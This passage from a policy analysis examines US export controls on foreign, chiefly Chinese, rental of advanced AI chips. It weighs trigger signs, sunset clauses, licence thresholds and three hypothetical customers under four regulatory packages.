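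Both scenarios require the United States to prevent smuggling and unregulated rentals, so both support the November rule's restrictions abroad, but they differ over rentals from American companies. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either. China would still continue replacing American chips.

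### Signs that could trigger action

A government that decides to wait can name in advance the developments that would make it act. Several developments that might justify cutting off foreign access to American cloud computing are already visible, though some are hard to measure.

| Sign | Reason to act | What it shows now |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frontier training done on rented chips | Leading Chinese models depend on rentals | Probably high for Alibaba and ByteDance; no published figure |
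| Military use | Armed forces or their suppliers use models trained on rented chips | Indirect evidence only |
| Chinese chip output | Substitutes are close enough to weaken a later restriction | Under 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 |
| Gap between American and Chinese models | The gap shrinks to a few months | About five to nine months |
| AI that builds its own successors | Small leads could become decisive | Not yet possible, but may be near |

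The share of training is the most useful sign because it shows what a restriction would stop. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their latest models in Southeast Asia, so this condition for restricting access was probably met before November. But a company could start training in Virginia without anyone except the parties to the contract noticing.

Military use is a poor trigger for restrictions because proof of it is likely to come late, if at all. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* cites a report that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory is among the blacklisted organisations getting round the controls, but even that does not show that a weapon depends on a rented chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security acted without such proof in its remote-access rule, basing the restriction on models "capable of supporting" military and intelligence work, including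 cyber-espionage and the development of weapons of mass destruction.

Chip output is harder to interpret, because a low figure can support either restricting early or waiting. While Huawei makes few chips, a restriction does the most damage, but waiting also carries little risk of making it useless. Officials should act before output rises, so they should watch for early signs such as Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory, and for a leading model that a Chinese company has trained entirely on Chinese chips. Hugging Face reported in October 2025 that developers had begun to train some models on Chinese chips.

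Estimates of the American lead over Chinese models vary. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, put it at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested that Chinese developers could end up as much as nine months behind. The House committees' report implies a gap of about five months in hacking. A restriction that added two to five months would greatly extend a lead of that size, which is a reason not to wait until the lead has nearly gone.

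Timing matters most if AI could build its own successors. According to Rhodium Group, people who expect this soon think the United States has a limited window, perhaps months long, to use its advantage in computing power. On this view, the restriction has to be in force before the window opens, because a developer cut off halfway through could already have the model it needed. People who expect gradual progress have more time to act, but also less reason to think that the value of denying access will double every year.

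### Steps between waiting and a ban

Reporting duties are the obvious first step for American data centres. Congress could require providers to tell BIS what restricted companies rent from them, so that waiting would give the government useful information. The drawback is that these companies could keep using the computing power in the meantime.

A sunset clause, which ends a measure on a set date unless officials renew it, makes it less risky to act early. Suppose a restriction costs 2 and is equally likely to bring a benefit of 5 or nothing. Officials will know which in a year, but waiting until then would reduce the benefit of 5 to 4. Acting now brings an average net gain of 0.5. Waiting brings an average of 1, because officials would act only in the good case, for a net gain of 2.

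Now suppose a restriction that proves worthless ends after a year, and customers return quickly enough to recover 1.5 of the cost. Acting now then has an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 0.5. The average is a gain of 1.25, which is better than waiting. A short restriction may also lead to less substitution, since a developer that expects to regain access to Nvidia chips has less reason to rewrite its software for other chips.

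Much of the cost may not be recovered when a rule lapses. Nanos and colleagues wrote on 4 December that "the status quo is not coming back", with suppliers and lenders already retreating from anything related to China. Banks may stay cautious even after the rule ends. The Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act has a ten-year sunset clause, which is far too long for a trial.

Congress could also pass the act and leave the powers in reserve. Even unused powers would have some effect. Latham & Watkins was already advising cloud companies in early 2026 to work out how the bill could change their obligations. BIS could act within weeks or months of a trigger, instead of waiting for a new Congress. But Chinese companies would have the same warning, and could use the time to train more models or stock up on other chips. If BIS let a clear trigger pass without acting, companies would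 soon stop worrying about the reserve powers.

BIS can use temporary licences for rentals abroad. It could license an existing rental for six months, on condition that the operator reports its use and adds no more chips, and then decide whether to renew. Each renewal would give Washington another chance to bargain, so it need not use all its leverage at once. The first chance comes soon, because the truce with China over rare earths and the affiliates rule expires on 10 January and existing rentals need licences by 17 February.

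## How broad should a restriction be?

A restriction on renting chips is easiest to enforce if its limits depend on things billing records show, such as the number of chips, and it applies regardless of what the chips compute, which is hard to check. The November rule mostly works like this, but its exemption for recommender systems depends on what the chips are used for. The rule also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, which are easy to identify and which Chinese companies could readily use instead.

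Three hypothetical customers illustrate how the options differ. All three rent from a European operator that is buying new chips for a data centre in Norway. A bank in Shanghai rents 100 B200s (3.6 million TPP) to detect fraud. A laboratory in Beijing, which is not on the Entity List, rents 15,000 (540 million TPP) to train a frontier model. A start-up in Kuala Lumpur, 20 per cent owned by a Chinese investor, rents 400 (14.4 million TPP) to train a model for Malay speakers.

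### Five choices

**Customers.** Barring all foreigners would save providers from working out which customers are Chinese. But as Tan points out, it would cost American companies a lot of revenue and anger other governments. It would also cut off the Malaysian start-up and nearly every other legitimate foreign user. A rule covering only companies headquartered in China would exempt the start-up but could still cover the bank. A rule covering only companies that officials have listed would exempt the bank too, but the laboratory could keep training until officials found grounds to list it.

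**Amount.** The simplest way to exempt the bank is to set a minimum size. Without one, a rule would cover a student in China who rents a single chip for an afternoon. Tan suggests that BIS examine licence applications only for clusters larger than frontier-scale training requires, but that threshold could be far too high. Some American sites have more than 100,000 Blackwell chips, or 3.6 billion TPP. A limit at that level would be 300 times the current limit and would allow even Tencent's contract in Japan. A limit a tenth as high would cover that contract but still allow INF Tech's rental in Indonesia and ByteDance's in Norway.

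IAPS describes three options for the items a law could cover: advanced AI chips alone, everything on the Commerce Control List, or everything under US export jurisdiction. The widest could reach ordinary office software. The middle option, which IAPS prefers, includes chip-design software, so BIS could require a licence when a Chinese engineer uses it on a foreign server. These options concern what Congress should let BIS regulate, which can sensibly be wider than what BIS restricts at first.

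A rule limited to advanced chips does not cover slower ones. Under the November rule, an operator could rent out 10,000 chips rated at 1,500 TPP each, or 15 million TPP in all, without a licence. Training a large model on them would be slow and clumsy, so this gap probably matters little. The gap would be bigger if BIS also exempted rentals of chips whose sale to China it is willing to consider, such as the H200, which it names in its January rule (BIS, 2026). The laboratory could then match its 15,000 B200s, at least in rated speed, by renting about 34,000 H200s.

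**Uses.** In criticising the first version of the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill, American Action Forum wanted controls to target specific dangers such as autonomous drones and targeting systems. Such controls would spare the bank, but also the laboratory, because a general-purpose model is a commercial product until someone puts it to military use. The think tank also suggested controlling "core models", the general models on which companies build applications. A rental rule for core models would cover the laboratory, but the operator would have to find out what its customer was training.

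A rule that covers only a few named countries delays honest buyers there, while a restricted company can rent computing power in another country. A worldwide rule leaves that company fewer alternatives but involves many more governments. Tan argues that restrictions should cover both foreign and American data centres, because restricting only one encourages customers to use the other.

### Four packages

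The table compares four combinations, all limited to advanced AI chips. For the first, second and fourth, it assumes that Congress has given BIS power over rentals in the United States.

| | Listed entities only | Tan's proposal | November rule | Worldwide licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Named companies and their majority-owned subsidiaries | Strict checks on listed companies and affiliates; audits of other large renters | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country | All foreign customers |
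| Amount | Any | Any for listed companies; above a threshold for others | Above 12 million TPP | Any, unless exempt |
| Uses | All | Mainly large-scale AI training | All except commercial recommendation | All |
| Places | Anywhere | Anywhere | Outside the United States | Anywhere |
| Shanghai bank, 100 chips | Can rent | Can rent | Can probably rent | Needs a licence, probably refused |
| Beijing laboratory, 15,000 chips | Can rent until listed | Faces an audit and perhaps a licence review | Operator needs a licence | Needs a licence, probably refused |
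| Malaysian start-up, 400 chips | Can rent | Can rent, perhaps after an audit | Can rent after an ownership check | Needs a licence or an exemption |

A list works well against companies the government already knows about. The laboratory isn't on any list, so the operator can serve it openly. Listing it later could stop the next training run, but by then the laboratory may have downloaded the first model.

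Tan's audits usefully depend on the size of an order, whatever nationality the customer claims. A new company in Dubai that ordered 15,000 chips would be audited. But an audit of the Beijing laboratory might only confirm its identity. Tan does not say whether BIS should then refuse a licence to an unlisted Chinese company, so the proposal needs a rule for deciding.

Under the November rule, the outcome depends heavily on where the chips are. If the start-up rents at home from a Malaysian operator that is buying new chips, the chip supplier needs a licence because of the destination. If the laboratory rents the same 15,000 chips in Virginia, nobody needs a licence. The laboratory is the customer Washington most wants to stop, yet it could start work while the start-up, which Washington has the least reason to restrict, waits months.

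The AI Diffusion Rule is the nearest precedent for a worldwide licence, although it covered chip shipments rather than rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security added licence exceptions to ease exports to destinations it considered low-risk. One exempted orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer outside the embargoed countries. A similar exception for rentals would cover the start-up's 400 chips, but someone would still have to confirm that the start-up was not Chinese. The more exceptions a worldwide licence has, the more it depends on the same identity checks as a narrower rule.

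### Headquarters, ownership or control

A headquarters test or a majority-ownership test would not restrict the Malaysian start-up, but a control test might. If the Chinese investor's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, its 20 per cent stake gives it 200 of every 280 votes, or 71 per cent. An investor with ordinary shares can also have a veto over the budget or the right to choose the chief executive, and such terms often appear only in private agreements.

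An ownership stake can also overstate an investor's influence. In 2022 Tencent reduced its stake in Sea, the Singaporean company behind the online shop Shopee, from 21.3 to 18.7 per cent, and agreed to hold less than 10 per cent of the votes. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, cites Sea as a company that would benefit from the recommender exemption. Sea probably does not need the exemption, because it has neither a Chinese headquarters nor a Chinese parent.

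Headquarters are easier to look up, but companies can move them. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved to Singapore in 2025. A headquarters test would count such a company as Singaporean even if most of its engineers had stayed in China. The test can also cover companies that few people would call Chinese. A German carmaker's subsidiary in Shanghai may count as headquartered in China in its own right, so an operator could need a licence to supply it with 400 B200s for work on self-driving cars.

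The best compromise is probably to restrict companies automatically if their headquarters, ultimate parent or majority owner is in China, since this can usually be checked from documents. BIS could deal with hidden control by naming particular companies and telling suppliers that they need a licence to serve them. This would be slower, and the delays could be long: Megaspeed was not listed until 17 months after it was inspected. But providers would not have to guess how much influence a minority investor had.

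BIS currently asks for more than that. Suppliers must check for any ownership or control by people in the restricted countries, although a small stake does not by itself create a licence requirement. Garekar expects that all data centres in Singapore will have to audit their clients' direct and indirect owners. BIS could say that a basic check is enough for a customer like the bank, whose order is far below the limit, and that a minority stake matters only if it brings control.

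### Training and running models

The Bureau of Industry and Security aims its rule at "training or running" advanced models. A rule for training alone would spare companies that only want to use a finished model, including most banks. But it would let a customer run a model to find weaknesses in foreign computer networks. The Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act lists offensive cyber operations and surveillance campaigns as examples of what it is meant to prevent.

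Training also increasingly involves running a model. A developer may have a model write ten answers to each question, choose the best and train on that one. Writing a token takes about two operations per active weight, while training on it takes about six. For each token it trains on, the developer uses about 20 operations per weight to write the ten answers and six to train, so running the model accounts for 77 per cent of the work. The developer could write the answers on rented chips abroad and train on its own chips in China. A rule that covered only training would therefore miss much of what it was supposed to stop, so BIS was right to cover both training and running.

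### Rented machines and finished services

IAPS would also extend the Senate's bill beyond rented machines to managed platforms, which would affect customers like the Beijing laboratory. Adding finished services such as chatbots would mainly affect customers like the Shanghai bank, whose staff may never train an AI model.

The strongest reason to include finished services is distillation, which controls on chip rentals can hardly affect. A licence requirement would add legal penalties but would not make fraudulent accounts easier to find. It could also cut off many users who have nothing to do with distillation. If Congress wants BIS to have this power, it should say which models and users the power is meant to cover.

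None of the four packages would stop foreign companies from running Chinese models on American chips, a practice that Bresnick says helps those models spread. Stopping it would require a rule about whose models a provider may run. Since anyone can download many of these models, such a rule would restrict American cloud companies more than the Chinese developers.

### A fixed limit and faster chips

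BIS set its limit in operations per second, so the limit allows fewer chips with each faster generation. The figure for Rubin, which Nvidia presented in January 2026, uses the company's stated training speed.

| Chip | TPP | Chips allowed under 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | about 5,000 | 2,403 |
| H100 (2022) | about 15,800 | 757 |
| B200 (2024) | 36,000 | 333 |
| Rubin (2026) | about 140,000 | 85 |

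If the Shanghai bank replaced its 100 B200s with 100 Rubin chips, its total would rise from 3.6 million TPP to 14 million. Its operator would then need a licence, even though the bank was still using the same number of chips to look for fraud. A fixed limit therefore catches more ordinary customers every year and can become too broad. It can become too narrow at the same time, because better training methods let a restricted company do more while staying under the limit.

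How BIS should adjust the limit depends on its aim. If it wants to preserve an American lead, it should raise the limit as the largest American clusters grow. To prevent a particular ability, such as building cyberattack tools, it should instead lower the limit as developers need less computing power to achieve that ability. An annual review would at least force officials to say which aim they were pursuing.

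### Criticisms of the new rule

The five-country licence requirement is the easiest part to criticise as too broad. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, objects that BIS did not publish its evidence for each country, and that being a centre for trade or electronics does not show that a country tolerates smuggling. BIS may have intelligence that it cannot publish. The evidence of smuggling through Malaysia is good, but the case for including Brazil is much harder to see.

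FDD (2025), a think tank allied with FDD Action, had suggested a clearer method. BIS would publish criteria such as a country's cybersecurity, export controls, screening of foreign investment and protection of academic research, then tighten controls where the risk of diversion was high and relax them for allies and partners. A government would then know what to change to get better treatment. Laws are an imperfect guide, though, since Singapore has strong ones and is still at the centre of several investigations.

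Singapore's response was polite but guarded. Its ministries said they were talking to American officials about "trusted access for Singapore companies", Garekar reports. The exemption for American companies makes access a sensitive issue, because a Singaporean cloud company needs a licence for chips that Amazon or Microsoft can install in Singapore after filing reports. BIS can defend the difference by arguing that it can punish American companies more easily. It could offer local operators similar treatment by approving named data centres in advance, as its 2024 programme for validated end users was meant to do.

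The counting rule for linked data centres could also catch customers who pose little danger. If an operator has 20 linked sites and each rents 20 B200s to a different small Chinese company, the total is 14.4 million TPP. The operator would need a licence if BIS adds the customers together, although each customer rents only 6 per cent of the limit. A competitor renting out the same number of chips from 20 unconnected sites would not need one. The Shanghai bank could lose its chips because other customers had used up the operator's allowance.

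BIS still has good reason to count linked sites together, because a single developer could otherwise spread its work across several buildings and stay below the limit in each. It could solve most of the problem by adding up the chips that each customer and its affiliates rent across the linked sites, without combining the chips of unrelated customers.

*Is it too narrow?* Leaving out American data centres is the more serious fault, but BIS lacks the legal power to fix it alone. Rogelberg reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. The Remote Access Security Act is before the same committee, so senators could ask him whether he wants that power and how widely the department would use it.

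The recommender exemption covers a type of system, not a company, so ByteDance does not escape the rule just because it owns TikTok. But to apply the exemption, the operator needs to know what each chip is doing, and it often cannot tell. BIS could require a licence instead, and normally grant it if the customer declares its work and lets an auditor inspect the software. Online shops and social media companies would face some delay and expense for harmless work. That seems reasonable for the largest clusters, and BIS could keep the exemption for smaller ones.

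### Breadth and enforcement

A narrower rule usually requires somebody to find out more. A supplier needs only the delivery address to apply a licence requirement for all chips going to Malaysia. It needs to know the customer's parent company and the number of chips to apply one for large rentals by restricted companies. If the rule also exempts certain uses, the operator has to know what the customer is computing. Each extra condition spares some innocent customers, but it is also one more thing that a dishonest customer can lie about.

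A broad rule moves much of this work from providers to BIS. If BIS assigned 100 of its 500 to 600 staff to rental licences, and each worked 1,800 hours a year and spent 40 hours on each application, they could decide 4,500 applications a year. If all 10,000 customers of the provider in the earlier screening example were foreign and each needed one application, deciding them would take those staff more than two years.

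| Who needs a licence | Applications from one provider | Providers BIS could handle in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every foreign customer | 10,000 | Less than half of one |
| Every large customer | 200 | 22 |
| Large restricted companies | 20 | 225 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a worldwide licence without a minimum size would be unworkable. BIS would have to approve most applications with little scrutiny or leave customers waiting for years. BIS could handle the applications in the last row only because the provider has already worked out which of its 200 large customers are restricted.

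Broad restrictions also create opponents, including some governments whose help BIS needs. The quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule turned several allied governments against it. Malaysia can inspect its data centres more easily than BIS can, but it has less reason to do so if American rules delay chips for its banks. Four days before BIS filed the rule, Malaysia said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of powerful chips, according to a Reuters report cited by the Korean news site iNews24. If Malaysia shared the records, BIS could learn more about who rents the chips from such a law than from requiring a licence for every shipment.

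Exempting small orders from the five-country requirement would win over some of these opponents, but it would make the rule less effective against smuggling. The shipments that Kondi traced were worth $268,000 on average, about the price of one server. Order size is therefore a poor way to identify likely smugglers, though it works fairly well for identifying restricted companies that might train a large model. BIS should keep a high limit for rentals and quickly approve trustworthy buyers of any size, instead of using one size limit for both problems.
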